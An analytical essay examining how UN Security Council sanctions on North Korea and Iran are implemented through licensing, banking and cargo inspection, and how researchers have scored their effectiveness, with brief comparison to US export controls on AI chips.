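# Do binding but weakly enforced restrictions slow the spread of dangerous technology? Security Council sanctions and AI export controls

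## What does a binding restriction without force require, and what would count as success?

The United Nations Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Council can give orders that every UN member must legally carry out, whereas the UN General Assembly can only make recommendations on questions of peace. Since the end of the Cold War, the Council has regularly used this power to impose sanctions, which include arms embargoes, asset freezes, travel bans and bans on selling particular goods. Several sets of sanctions are meant to keep nuclear and missile technology away from a particular country. The Council can impose sanctions without authorising anyone to use force against violators, and breaches carry no automatic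 penalty.

Whether such orders slow the spread of a technology is disputed, and governments now face a version of this question with AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips under its own law, but no Security Council resolution obliges other states to join in.

### What the Charter obliges states to do

The Council's powers come from the Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty. Under Article 25, members "agree to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. A state gives this consent once, by joining, and the Council does not need its signature for each decision.

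The Security Council can use its strongest powers only after determining, under Article 39, that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. Article 41 then allows measures short of armed force. It lists cutting economic relations, transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic relations, but only as examples, so the Council has been free to add asset freezes and travel bans. If the Council considers that these measures would be inadequate, or have proved so, Article 42 allows it to use force by air, sea or land, for instance in a blockade. The drafters expected members to put troops at the Council's disposal by special agreement. No state has ever concluded one, so in practice the Council authorises willing states to use their own forces.

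Article 103 of the UN Charter gives duties under the Charter priority over conflicting duties under other international agreements. A government that has promised reactor parts to Iran in a bilateral treaty cannot use the treaty to justify the sale once the Security Council has banned it.

Decisions of this kind need nine votes out of fifteen, and any permanent member can veto them by voting against. The veto shaped the resolutions on North Korea and Iran, and it will matter for anything the Council might order on AI.

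North Korea announced a nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006) contains the full text and the speeches. In paragraph 8 the Council "decides" that all member states shall prevent the supply of heavy arms, listed nuclear and missile items, and luxury goods to North Korea. The duty covers a state's territory, its nationals, and ships and aircraft under its flag. States must also freeze the assets of people and firms that the Council or its committee names. But states "are called upon" to inspect cargo, within their own laws and consistently with international law. The ban is therefore compulsory, while the inspection that would reveal a breach is closer to a request. China voted for the text but said at the same meeting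 that it did not approve of inspecting North Korean cargo.

Resolution 1718 cites Article 41, and its paragraph 16 requires further decisions for any additional measures. Paulus and Müller (2006), in *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*, explain that this wording blocked any later claim that the Council had already authorised military action, an ambiguity that had troubled the debate over the Iraq war. The Council had little choice, because China and Russia would not have supported force under Article 42, as RSIS (2006), a Singapore school of international studies, pointed out at the time.

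Resolution 1737 on Iran, adopted on 23 December 2006, was also binding but did not permit the use of force. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) reports that the American representative told the Council the text compelled all member states to deny Iran the technology, and that the Russian representative said the measures should not permit the use of force.

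The Iran text leaves governments more discretion than the American speech suggests. It bans one set of nuclear and missile items outright. For a second list of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and weapons uses), the ban applies only "if the State determines" that they would contribute to uranium enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work. The same test applies to unlisted items, which makes that clause a catch-all control. Every state must prevent such sales, but each exporting government decides for itself whether the ban covers a given pump or valve.

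Even the condition in Article 39 is loose in practice. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, a chapter of *The UN Security Council and International Law*, notes that the Council sanctioned Iran without expressly determining that a threat to the peace existed. The chapter argues that the Council should make that determination first, though in Iran's case it was arguably implicit.

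A Council order can bind a state to obligations even after it tries to leave the treaty that created them, as the North Korean case shows most clearly. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty has an exit clause. The Council imposed the treaty's obligations on North Korea anyway through Resolution 1718. Paulus and Müller point out that a party may leave a treaty but has no lawful way out of a decision under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that contains Articles 39 to 42. North Korea's representative "totally rejected" the resolution on the day of the vote. The resolution remained binding, but its legal force did not make North Korea comply.

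### Binding, detected, punished

People often conflate three things when they call a restriction "strong" or "weak": whether it is binding, whether anyone notices when a state or trader breaks it, and whether the violator faces consequences.

States have openly broken or refused binding rules. Argentina's representative voted for Resolution 1718 and told the same meeting that his country did not intend to legislate on dual-use material, even though the resolution's lists included dual-use goods. During the Bosnian war, the Organization of the Islamic Conference, a bloc of Muslim-majority states, called the Council's arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia illegal as applied to Bosnia. Its members declared themselves free of the embargo and urged other states to supply weapons. In 1998 the Organisation of African Unity gave notice that its members would stop applying the sanctions on Libya unless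 Britain and the United States, both permanent members of the Council, accepted a trial of the Lockerbie bombing suspects in a third country. Both accepted. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* finds no legal justification for such defiance, but it identifies the Council's dependence on member states to carry out its decisions as the most important check on the Council's power. Detection was not the difficulty in these cases, because the states announced what they were doing.

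Punishment can fall on a state or a trader. The Charter provides few penalties for states, and none follows automatically from a breach. The General Assembly may suspend the rights of a member against which the Council has taken enforcement action, and it may expel a member that persistently violates the Charter's principles. Both steps require a recommendation from the Council, which is again subject to the veto. As a lesser step, the Council can vote for new sanctions.

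Traders face punishment only under national law. Suppose a dealer can earn $100,000 on a forbidden sale, with a 5 per cent risk of discovery and a fine of $1 million. The expected fine is $50,000, so the sale is profitable. If the fine rises to $3 million, the expected fine is $150,000 and the sale is no longer profitable. But if the dealer's home country has not outlawed the sale, there is no fine, and even with better detection the dealer can lose at most the cargo. A Security Council order to states can therefore fail because a state has no domestic law to enforce it.

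The table places four kinds of restriction on these scales.

| Restriction | Whom it binds | How breaches come to light | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary supplier group, e.g. the Nuclear Suppliers Group | No one in international law; participants follow common lists by choice | Participants' own licensing offices and intelligence services | Diplomatic pressure, unless a national law covers the sale |
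| Article 41 embargo, e.g. Resolution 1718 | All UN members | Reports by states, committee inquiries, cargo inspections by willing states | No automatic penalty; the Council may vote new measures |
| Embargo with authorised naval interception, e.g. Iraq from 1990 | All UN members | Warships halt and inspect shipping | The cargo goes no further; still no automatic penalty for the state that let it leave |
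| National export law with criminal penalties, e.g. US controls on AI chips | People and firms under that state's jurisdiction | Customs officers, investigators, end-use checks | Fines and prison, if the offender is within reach |

In practice, the rows overlap. John Bolton, then the American ambassador to the UN, said the United States would use control lists from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group to help carry out Resolution 1718. Resolution 1737 incorporated the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists by document number. Every UN member therefore had to withhold, wholly or on conditions, items that a group of exporters had voluntarily agreed to watch. Each member then has to put the obligation into national law before it applies to dealers.

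Naval interception changes how violations are detected much more than it changes the duty to comply. The UN Security Council's Resolution 665 (1990) called upon states with warships near Iraq to use "such measures commensurate to the specific circumstances as may be necessary" to halt shipping and inspect cargoes. The words "calls upon" usually mark a non-binding request, but here they authorized states to stop ships. Paulus and Müller read the corresponding clause on North Korea much more narrowly. In their view, it could hardly justify boarding a foreign vessel on the high seas without the consent of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Eleven years after that clause, the position had barely changed. The UN Security Council's Resolution 2375 (2017) called on states to inspect suspect vessels on the high seas "with the consent of the flag State". An earlier draft, excerpted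 on the advocacy site Human Rights Voices, would have let states inspect designated ships without consent and use "all necessary measures" to do so. The final text left the North Korean embargo in the second row of the table.

Unlike an Article 41 embargo, a national export law can put a smuggler in prison but places no duty on any other government. A country without chip controls breaks no international obligation when it lets restricted American chips pass through its ports. Doing so may strain its relations with the United States, and its companies may lose access to American goods, but that pressure comes from another state and not from any obligation under Article 25.

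### What sanctions are for, and how to tell whether they worked

Success depends on what the Council was trying to do. United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* distinguishes three aims: to coerce a target into changing its behaviour, to constrain it from carrying on a forbidden activity, and to signal that it has violated an international norm. One resolution usually pursues all three. The Council describes its measures in the preamble to Resolution 1737 as meant "to persuade Iran to comply" and "also to constrain Iran's development of sensitive technologies". When the Council voted on Resolution 1718, the British representative said its purpose was to change the behaviour of the leaders in Pyongyang, while Bolton also spoke of a message to "other would-be proliferators". The choice of banned goods reflects these different aims too. A ban on missile parts makes missiles harder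 to build, while a ban on luxury goods makes sense only as pressure on the people who enjoy them.

These aims can conflict. Coercion needs a believable offer to lift the sanctions, and Russia and China both stressed in 2006 that compliance would end them. But a government that mainly wants to constrain a weapons programme has reason to keep the embargo for as long as the programme could restart. Signalling can also make it hard to say what full compliance would be. United Nations University notes that Council texts sometimes rest on a "calculated ambiguity", which leads to compromise wording and an ever longer list of demands.

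People cite five kinds of results as success, and each kind needs its own comparison with what would have happened without the restriction.

- States pass laws. This is the easiest to count, because statutes are public. The relevant comparison is with the laws that states would have passed anyway, under pressure from trading partners or a supplier group.
- Shipments stop. Seizure figures are a poor guide here. A rise in seizures may mean better inspection or more smuggling, and the shipments that matter most are the ones nobody found. The useful comparison is between what the target obtained and what it would have bought in an open market.
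- The programme costs more or takes longer. Suppose a state tests a weapon after ten years of work. If it would have needed eight years without the embargo, the embargo bought two. If its own engineering failures would have taken up the ten years regardless, the embargo bought nothing, and an observer who sees only the date of the test cannot tell the two cases apart.
- The programme ends. Here the rival explanations are a war, a change of government, or a bargain in which the sanctions were one item among several.
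- Other states are deterred. A government that looked at North Korea's isolation and never started a programme leaves almost no trace, and neither does a government that never wanted one.

A restriction can do well on one of these and badly on the next. A hundred countries can pass export laws that their customs services lack the staff to apply. But if firms in only three countries make an essential part, those three governments can cut off the supply through diligent enforcement, and the laws of the other 190 hardly matter for that part. Shipments can stop while the programme continues with stockpiled or domestically made parts. An embargo that delays a bomb by several years has failed as coercion if the bomb is eventually built, but it may have worked very well as constraint, since the delay gives time for diplomacy or a change of mind.

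It is harder to judge what would have happened without UN sanctions than without most other policies, because UN sanctions are almost always combined with other measures. United Nations University, using a database of the Council's targeted sanctions, reports that diplomacy and mediation accompanied them in 97 per cent of cases, regional or unilateral sanctions in about 90 per cent, and the threat or use of force in 62 per cent. In about 70 per cent, the regional or unilateral sanctions came first. A country under a UN embargo has therefore usually been under an American or European one as well, often for longer, and its officials tend not to distinguish between the two. When such a country slows down or gives in, the Council's order is only one possible cause. Most of these cases also concern civil wars and other armed conflicts, where the Council wanted a ceasefire or a peace settlement,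 so an average across all of them is at best indirect evidence about whether sanctions slow the spread of centrifuges and missile parts.

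## How does a Security Council order stop a shipment, and where can it fail?

The UN has no customs service, so a Security Council ban stops a machine part only if a licensing officer, a bank clerk or a port inspector in a member state enforces it. A hypothetical case shows when each of them can act.

Suppose that in the summer of 2016 a factory receives a $60,000 order for four spindles, the powered shafts that hold the cutting tool in a computer-controlled milling machine. The buyer, a small trading company in a second country, names a local furniture maker as the end user, but the real customer is a plant in North Korea that makes missile parts. The crate will change ships in a third country, and the second ship flies the flag of a fourth. Orders roughly like this do occur. The UN Panel of Experts (2013), which investigated breaches of the North Korea sanctions, included attempts to buy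 computer-controlled machine tools in a list of cases.

The newest rules at that moment are in Resolution 2270, which the Council adopted in March 2016. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016) prints it in full. All four governments must stop the spindles, because the embargo covers supply through a state's territory, by its nationals and on ships under its flag. It also covers brokers who arrange a sale between two other countries, according to the UN Security Council's *Fact Sheet compiling certain measures imposed by Security Council resolutions* (2017). Any one of the four governments can stop the crate if it is careful, but each can assume that another will check.

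### From the vote to the export licence

The UN notifies foreign ministers of a new resolution by letter. It faxed the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2094 (2013)* to John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, the afternoon after the vote. The resolution obliges the exporting state to "prevent" the sale and lets its government decide how. Some governments can issue a regulation at once under an existing law, while others have to ask parliament for a new one. The European Union makes common rules for its members, and an implementation report received by the UN Security Council (2013) shows that these rules include the cargo inspection duty from Resolution 2094.

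Agencies then pass the text down to the people who handle goods. The Philippine Bureau of Customs' *United Nations Security Council Res. No. 2270* (2016) is a customs circular that repeats the resolution's paragraphs, including the one on inspecting cargo. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Shipping Circular No. 23 of 2017* (2017) attached two later resolutions and advised shipowners and shipmasters to comply fully. Such notices make the duty known, but the factory commits no crime unless the exporting state has also outlawed the sale.

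The Council's usual response to slow governments has been to ask for a report. In the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1874 (2009)* it "calls upon" members to report within 45 days on what they have done. By September 2017, in Resolution 2375, it "decides" that they shall report within ninety days, which makes silence itself a breach. Resolution 2270 told the committee to give priority to states that had never reported at all. (Resolution 1540 separately obliges every state to have export controls, whichever country the goods are going to.)

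The licensing office next needs to know which goods the ban covers. The Council has mostly avoided writing its own technical lists. Resolution 1874 extends the embargo to the items in two documents of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Those documents contain the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists, one of specifically nuclear goods, such as reactor parts, and one of dual-use items. Carisch, Rickard-Martin and Meister (2017), in *Back to the Future*, record that the sanctions on Iran and North Korea drew on the same sources. The Council also used the Missile Technology Control Regime's list for missile goods and the Australia Group's list for chemical and biological goods.

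Like Resolution 1737 on Iran, the North Korea resolutions cite voluntary control lists and make them binding on every UN member, but only for trade with the target country. The North Korea resolutions don't stop a state outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group from selling a listed pump to anyone else.

Borrowing also fixes the list at a particular edition. Resolution 1874 cited the seventh revision of the nuclear dual-use list in 2009, and the Security Council's fact sheet of January 2017 cited the ninth. When the suppliers add an item, other states must withhold it only once the UN adopts the newer edition. To keep this delay short, the Council ordered the sanctions committee in Resolution 2094 to update the lists every year, and said it would complete the first update itself within thirty days if the committee missed its deadline. This fallback matters because any of the fifteen members can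 block the committee, but only a permanent member can block the Council alone.

Suppose the list covers complete milling machines above a certain accuracy but omits spare spindles. The officer can then refuse the licence only under a catch-all control. The catch-all clause in Resolution 2094 (2013) "calls upon and allows" states to block any item that they determine could contribute to North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes. Under that clause, an officer could refuse the spindles with the Council's backing but could also approve them without breaking an obligation. Resolution 2270 (2016) instead "decides" that the embargo shall apply to any such item, so the state must refuse the licence if the officer concludes that the spindles could help a missile plant.

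But the duty still begins only when "the State determines" that the item could contribute, so somebody has to be suspicious first. An office with two engineers and four thousand applications a year will probably believe the furniture maker is real, and then the duty does not begin. Another catch-all rule needs less judgment, because the officer has to recognise a name and does not need to understand spindles. According to the Security Council's fact sheet, states must block any item if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a person or firm on the UN's sanctions list is sending it, receiving it or arranging the transfer.

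The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* made the technical question far less important by banning the sale of all industrial machinery to North Korea. It defines machinery by chapters 84 and 85 of the Harmonized System, the tariff code that customs services worldwide use on declarations. Parts for milling machines fall under chapter 84, so a customs officer can apply the rule to them without knowing anything about accuracy or missile plants. The only exception is for spare parts that keep North Korea's civilian airliners safe. But the rule doesn't help if the papers name a furniture maker in another country.

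### Payment

The trading company pays by bank transfer. Its bank sees names, an amount and perhaps an invoice, and compares the names with the list of people and firms whose assets states must freeze. The freeze also covers companies that a listed person owns or controls, so the bank is supposed to ask who owns or controls its customer.

The financial clauses became stricter along with the others. In 2009 the Council asked states ("calls upon") to prevent financial services that could contribute to the weapons programmes, and in Resolution 2094 it required them to do so ("decides"). Resolution 2270 then ordered states to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks within ninety days. Banks use these accounts with one another to pass on payments across borders. Without them, a North Korean bank cannot easily pay a foreign factory in its own name, so it needs a front company abroad,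 such as the one in this example.

Much of the everyday pressure on banks comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its Recommendation 7 covers financial sanctions against proliferation, which in practice means freezing the assets of those the Council has listed. In Resolution 2270, the Council "calls upon" states to apply it. FATF's recommendations are not binding in themselves, but FATF reviews how well countries apply them and publicly names those with serious deficiencies, which makes foreign banks warier of customers from those countries. Many finance ministries probably worry more immediately about being named than about a letter from a UN committee. But a bank that follows every rule may still let the payment through if neither the trading company nor its owner is on any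 list.

### Inspection in port and at sea

A shipment can still be inspected at a transit port after its licence and payment have gone through. For years, whether port authorities had to open the crate depended on whether the Security Council resolution used the word "decides", or only "calls upon".

| Resolution | Cargo on a state's own territory | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| 1874 (June 2009) | "Calls upon" states to inspect if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion | "Calls upon" states to inspect on the high seas with the flag state's consent; "decides" that a flag state that refuses shall direct the ship to a port |
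| 2094 (March 2013) | "Decides" that states shall inspect if they have credible information giving such grounds | "Decides" that states shall close their ports to a ship that refused an inspection its flag state had authorised |
| 2270 (March 2016) | "Decides" that states shall inspect cargo to or from North Korea, with no need for suspicion | "Decides" that states shall close their ports to ships if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is banned cargo aboard |
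| 2375 (September 2017) | Rule of 2270 continues | Consent still necessary on the high seas; if the flag state neither consents nor directs the ship to a port, the committee "shall consider" listing the ship |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Rule of 2270 continues | "Decides" that states shall impound a suspect ship in port, and "may" do so in their territorial waters |

The 2009 text only asks states to inspect cargo, but it "decides" that they "shall" seize and dispose of any banned goods an inspection finds. A port that inspected nothing therefore had nothing to seize and stayed within the rules. Each inspection also required the state to send the committee a prompt, detailed report, so port officials who wanted to avoid extra work had good reason not to inspect.

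Resolution 2094 closed part of this gap by requiring states to inspect cargo when they had credible information. But a government that did not want to inspect could say its information was not credible, and nobody had the authority to overrule it. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued in *Is United Nations Security Council Resolution 2094 tougher than previous resolutions?* that the strength of the new measures would depend on the willingness and resources of the states applying them, above all China. Most North Korean cargo, including illicit military and dual-use goods, passed through Chinese ports and airspace.

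Resolution 2270 removed the condition of reasonable suspicion. King's College London's *New UN and US sanctions on North Korea* (2016) identified this as the most important of the new measures. The legal site Lawfare also concluded that the condition was gone, because the paragraph on cargo doesn't include it, though the resolution does elsewhere. States quickly began to enforce the new rule, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Adopt New North Korea Sanctions*, which also noted that the resolution named 31 ships as subject to the asset freeze.

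Two weaknesses remained. The paragraph does not specify how thorough an inspection has to be, so a state could claim to comply by just reading the cargo manifest. More seriously, the duty applies only to cargo that comes from North Korea, is going there, travels on a North Korean ship, or involves a North Korean broker or a listed firm. The spindles are covered because North Korea is their real destination, but the inspector sees an invoice between two other countries and a crate that looks like thousands of others on the quay that the resolution does not cover.

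This is also why several checks in a row give less protection than one might expect. Suppose the licensing office, the bank, the exporting country's customs and the transit port each have a 30 per cent chance of catching the spindles. If the checks were independent, the crate would get past all four about 24 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so together they would catch roughly three such orders in four. But all four rely on the same false statement about the furniture maker. If the first official believes it, the others usually will too, and the combined chance of catching the crate may be little better than 30 per cent. A check that uses different evidence, such as a visit to the furniture maker or a tip from an intelligence service, helps much more. Resolution 2397 made such information somewhat easier to get, because a state that suspects a North Korean shipment may ask other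 states involved for shipping details, and they "shall respond as promptly as possible".

If a tip arrives only after the second ship has sailed, a warship still needs the flag state's consent to inspect the ship on the high seas. If the flag state refuses, it must send the ship to a convenient port for inspection. A flag state that does neither is in breach, but the consequences set out in Resolution 2375 fall on the ship. The committee "shall consider" putting the ship on the sanctions list, and the flag state must strike it off its register only if the committee lists it. The resolution allows only warships and other government vessels to carry out these inspections, and it exempts ships with sovereign immunity. It also states that it creates no new customary law, evidently because the Council did not want anyone to cite North Korea as a precedent for stopping ships elsewhere.

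In December 2017 the Council put pressure on shipowners without changing the rule on consent. Under Resolution 2397, every state "shall de-register" a ship that it has reasonable grounds to believe took part in banned trade, and no other state may register that ship unless the committee approves. Deregistration matters because the law of the sea allows a warship to board a vessel that has no nationality. But it requires the flag state to act against a paying customer, and some registries earn their income from shipowners who chose them because they ask few questions.

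### Committee, panel and list

If the transit port opens the crate, the state must seize the spindles and report to the sanctions committee. If the port misses the crate, the committee may not learn about it until a defector talks or another shipment leads investigators to the same trading company.

The committee has the same fifteen members as the Council, usually represented by less senior diplomats. It grants exemptions, answers governments' questions and decides whom to list. It acts by consensus, so an elected member has as much power to block a decision as China or the United States. A member often proposes a name in writing, and the proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline. An objection can protect a company for a long time. Resolution 1718 provided for a list in October 2006, but the committee put no firm on it until April 2009, after a North Korean rocket launch. According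 to the Arms Control Association, the United States had proposed 11 firms and Japan 14, and the committee listed three.

The Council repeatedly pressed the committee to do more. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2087 (2013)* told it to review reported violations and "take action as appropriate", which could include listing those who had helped with evasion. Three years later, Resolution 2270 directed it to list additional people and firms. The committee still needed consensus to act, so when the Council wanted to be sure that someone was listed, it named them in an annex to the resolution, as Resolution 2397 did with sixteen individuals and North Korea's armed forces ministry. Disagreement among the permanent members can also stop a committee's work altogether, as it has with the Iran committee.

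The committee's diplomats cannot trace a spindle themselves, so the Council gave them a panel of experts. Resolution 1874 created the panel with up to seven members, later eight, for a year at a time. Its job was to gather and analyse information from governments, UN bodies and others, especially on incidents of non-compliance, and to recommend improvements. After a seizure, the experts can ask to examine the goods, note the serial numbers, write to the manufacturer and follow the invoices back through the trading company. Company registers and ship-tracking data help them connect cases. If they find the same director behind three companies, they may uncover a network that no single customs service could have seen.

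The panel had no right to search an office or question a witness, because the Council only "urges" states to cooperate with it. If a government refused a visit or ignored a letter, the panel could only say so in its report. The experts worked under the committee's direction and needed the Council to keep renewing their mandate, which it did until a Russian veto ended the panel in 2024. Their strongest tool was publicity, since a bank or prosecutor anywhere could use the findings in a published report. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014), for example, circulated one of their reports, which was 127 pages long.

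*Targeted Sanctions*, a study of UN practice over 25 years, finds in its *Conclusion* (2016) that new resolutions routinely provide for a committee, listing criteria, reports by states and a panel of experts. More recently the Council has added powers to inspect and seize goods, especially in the proliferation cases. Yet neither the committee nor the panel can fine or sentence anyone. The Council created both as subsidiary bodies, the panel to find facts and the committee to list sanctions targets. If a state ignores its duties, the panel can only criticize it in a report, and any new measures need a vote of the Council itself.

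The trading company is the easiest target. If all fifteen members agree, the committee adds it to the list, and every state must then freeze its assets and stop its nationals from supplying it with funds. The spindle order would now fail at the first check, because the licensing officer would find the buyer's name on the list. The owner can respond by registering another company under another name. Resolution 2270 instructs the committee to add new aliases and front companies to its list every twelve months, but in many countries setting up a company takes only a few days.

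## Do such restrictions work on average?

One smuggler evading a listing by reopening a blacklisted company under a new name is weak evidence about how often the Council's sanctions achieve their aims. Scholars who scored the Council's sanctions found that most fell short. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found that American sanctions against nuclear programmes also rarely stopped those already under way. Yet he counts the sanctions as a success because he thinks the threat of them kept other programmes from starting.

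### How researchers scored the Council's record

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than forty scholars and practitioners, studies the UN's "targeted" sanctions, which are aimed at particular people, firms, goods or sectors rather than a whole economy. Its database covers 1991 to 2013. *Statement for the Record* (Eckert 2016), written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by one of the project's leaders, gives the total as 23 country regimes divided into 63 episodes.

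An episode is a period in which the sanctions on one country stay broadly the same. A new one usually begins when a Council resolution changes the type of sanctions, the target, the purpose or the enforcement. The researchers divided the regimes into episodes because some had changed so much. For example, by 2012 the measures on Somalia had lasted twenty years, and their original targets no longer mattered. But this method counts a country again each time the Council substantially revises the sanctions on it. Several episodes may share one government, one economy and one set of smugglers, so they are not independent tests.

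The coders gave each episode two scores for each aim the Council was pursuing. One runs from 1 to 5 and records the outcome.

| Score | Coercion: what the target did | Constraint: what the target experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignored the resolution | No discernible constraint |
| 2 | Joined talks, which might settle the dispute or only delay it | Costs it could manage; a nuisance |
| 3 | Made significant concessions | Slightly higher costs, shown for instance by rerouted trade or delayed activity |
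| 4 | Met most of the Council's objectives | Higher costs and minor changes of strategy |
| 5 | Met all the main objectives | Much higher costs and changes of strategy |

The other score runs from 0 to 5 and measures how much the UN sanctions contributed to the outcome. A 2 means other measures, such as military force or diplomacy, mattered more. A 3 means the sanctions reinforced those measures, and a 5 means they were the single most important factor. An episode is "effective" only if the outcome score is at least 4 and the contribution score is at least 3. It is "mixed" if the outcome score is 3 and the contribution score is at least 3, and ineffective otherwise. So if a target met every demand mainly because an army was approaching its capital, the sanctions count as ineffective. For signalling, the outcome score depends on how clearly the Council stated the norm and how isolated the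 target became.

*How and when do sanctions work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, reports that on this scoring UN sanctions were effective in 10 per cent of attempts to coerce and 27 per cent of attempts to constrain or to signal. It compares these rates with a database of almost 200 cases at the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics institute, in which sanctions reached their goals about one time in three. The difference doesn't show that UN sanctions do worse than national ones, because the Peterson cases include unilateral sanctions and embargoes on whole economies, and the consortium counts a success only if UN sanctions visibly helped to produce it.

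The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's percentages also depend heavily on judgement. *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), its early report on 56 episodes, describes such databases as thousands of "semi-subjective judgments". It put the success rates at 13 per cent for coercion, 42 per cent for constraint and 43 per cent for signalling. The rate for constraint later fell to 27 per cent, although the database had grown by only seven episodes. The earlier rate represented 22 successes in about 52 attempts. Even if all seven additional episodes had been failures, the rate would have dropped only to 22 in 59, or about 37 per cent. The rest of the fall must come from changes in how the researchers scored or divided the existing episodes.

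One of the report's examples of success shows how much discretion the coders had. Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing on 5 April 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions. The researchers start a new episode on that date and score it 4 for coercion, partly because Libya surrendered the suspects. Another coder could reasonably have credited the surrender to the previous episode, when the sanctions were in force.

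Another problem is that the constraint scale measures costs and changes of strategy, not how many months or years a weapons programme lost. Delay appears by name only in the description of a score of 3, which is too low to count as effective. A target could also earn a 4 by paying more for parts and changing suppliers, even if its engineers finished on schedule. The 27 per cent is therefore not the share of cases in which sanctions slowed a programme.

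In the 2012 report, every episode of effective constraint had a sanctions committee, and these episodes were more likely than average to have a panel of experts and reports by member states. Ineffective attempts had less enforcement of travel bans and asset freezes, and fewer detentions of ships. The report presents these only as correlations. The Council may set up panels where its members already care most, in which case the panels would accompany success without causing much of it.

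### About seven episodes concern nuclear programmes

Eckert gives non-proliferation as the main objective of 11 per cent of the 63 episodes, or about 7. Armed conflict accounts for 59 per cent, counter-terrorism for 14 per cent and support for democracy for 10 per cent. The non-proliferation episodes cover only two governments, Iran's and North Korea's.

Eckert describes the sanctions on both countries as aimed primarily at constraint, so the 27 per cent rate is the more relevant comparison. Both headline rates, however, combine these episodes with the civil wars.

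Seven episodes are in any case too few to give a reliable success rate. If each had a 27 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, about one such set in nine would contain no successes, and about one in eleven would contain four or more. A researcher who saw either result could not tell whether sanctions on nuclear programmes work worse or better than others, or whether the result was due to chance.

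The averages also combine very different kinds of sanctions. Eckert reports that bans on commodities such as diamonds and timber, which reduce what a government or rebel group can earn, look highly effective, with a 69 per cent success rate at constraining targets. Arms embargoes, which restrict what targets can buy, appear in 89 per cent of episodes and do worst, especially when the Council imposes nothing else. The consortium's 2012 report puts bans on dual-use goods for weapons programmes in the same category as arms embargoes. The poor record of arms embargoes is a reason for caution about technology bans, but the comparison is imperfect because arms dealers serving a civil war can usually find another source of rifles, while few firms make some of the parts for a uranium centrifuge.

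The database also omits the UN's largest attempt to disarm a country, the near-total ban on trade with Iraq that began in 1990, because the researchers excluded comprehensive embargoes. They treated the sanctions on Libya in the 1990s as a response to terrorism, so Libya's later surrender of its weapons programmes does not count as a non-proliferation result.

### Programmes that never started

A more basic problem is that the database contains only sanctions the Council imposed, so it omits cases in which a government changed course because it feared sanctions. This omission is central to Miller's argument in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014).

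Miller assumes that leaders weigh the risk of sanctions before they begin a nuclear weapons programme. States that depend on the United States for trade, aid or military protection have the most to lose. Until the 1970s, such states could doubt that the United States would punish them. Congress then made the threat credible by passing laws that committed the government to sanctions against states taking certain steps towards a bomb. Miller argues that dependent states mostly avoided starting weapons programmes after that. The governments that went ahead were isolated and had already accepted the likely penalty, so sanctions seldom changed their minds once imposed.

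This is a selection effect, and it can make a successful policy look like a failure. The following numbers are invented. In world A, 20 states would start a nuclear programme without the threat of sanctions. The threat deters 15. The other five start, and sanctions stop one of them. In world B, only five states ever want a programme. All five start, and sanctions again stop one.

| Invented example | World A | World B |
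|---|---|---|
| States that would start without a threat | 20 | 5 |
| Deterred by the threat | 15 | 0 |
| Programmes started | 5 | 5 |
| Stopped by sanctions | 1 | 1 |
| Observed success rate | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Programmes prevented or stopped | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

In both worlds, 20 per cent of the sanctions that governments imposed succeeded. This low rate doesn't prove that sanctions fail, as world A shows, but it is also consistent with a policy that deterred nobody, as in world B. To tell the two worlds apart, a researcher needs evidence about states that never faced sanctions.

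Miller tests whether the threat of American sanctions deters states from pursuing nuclear weapons, using a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. If it does, dependence on the United States should make a state less likely to pursue them after the threat became credible in the late 1970s, and should matter less before then. He reports evidence of this pattern. He also compiled a data set of American non-proliferation sanctions and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes in detail.

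Miller extended the argument in a 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses the book and includes a response from Miller. One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, notes that, by the book's count, imposed sanctions succeeded in 3 of 22 cases, or about 14 per cent. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

The theory also predicts that imposed sanctions should work when the target has misjudged them. South Korea and Taiwan had begun their programmes before the American laws existed, and both gave in to pressure. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down after facing wider international penalties than they may have expected. These cases fit the argument well, but they are weaker evidence than the comparison across countries, because a researcher can usually find some miscalculation after a government has given way.

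### How much of the restraint did American threats cause?

The reviewers largely accept that American sanctions helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann concludes from Miller's analysis that without the sanctions there would be far more than nine nuclear powers today. The reviewers mostly question how much the sanctions contributed, and the most serious doubt is about timing.

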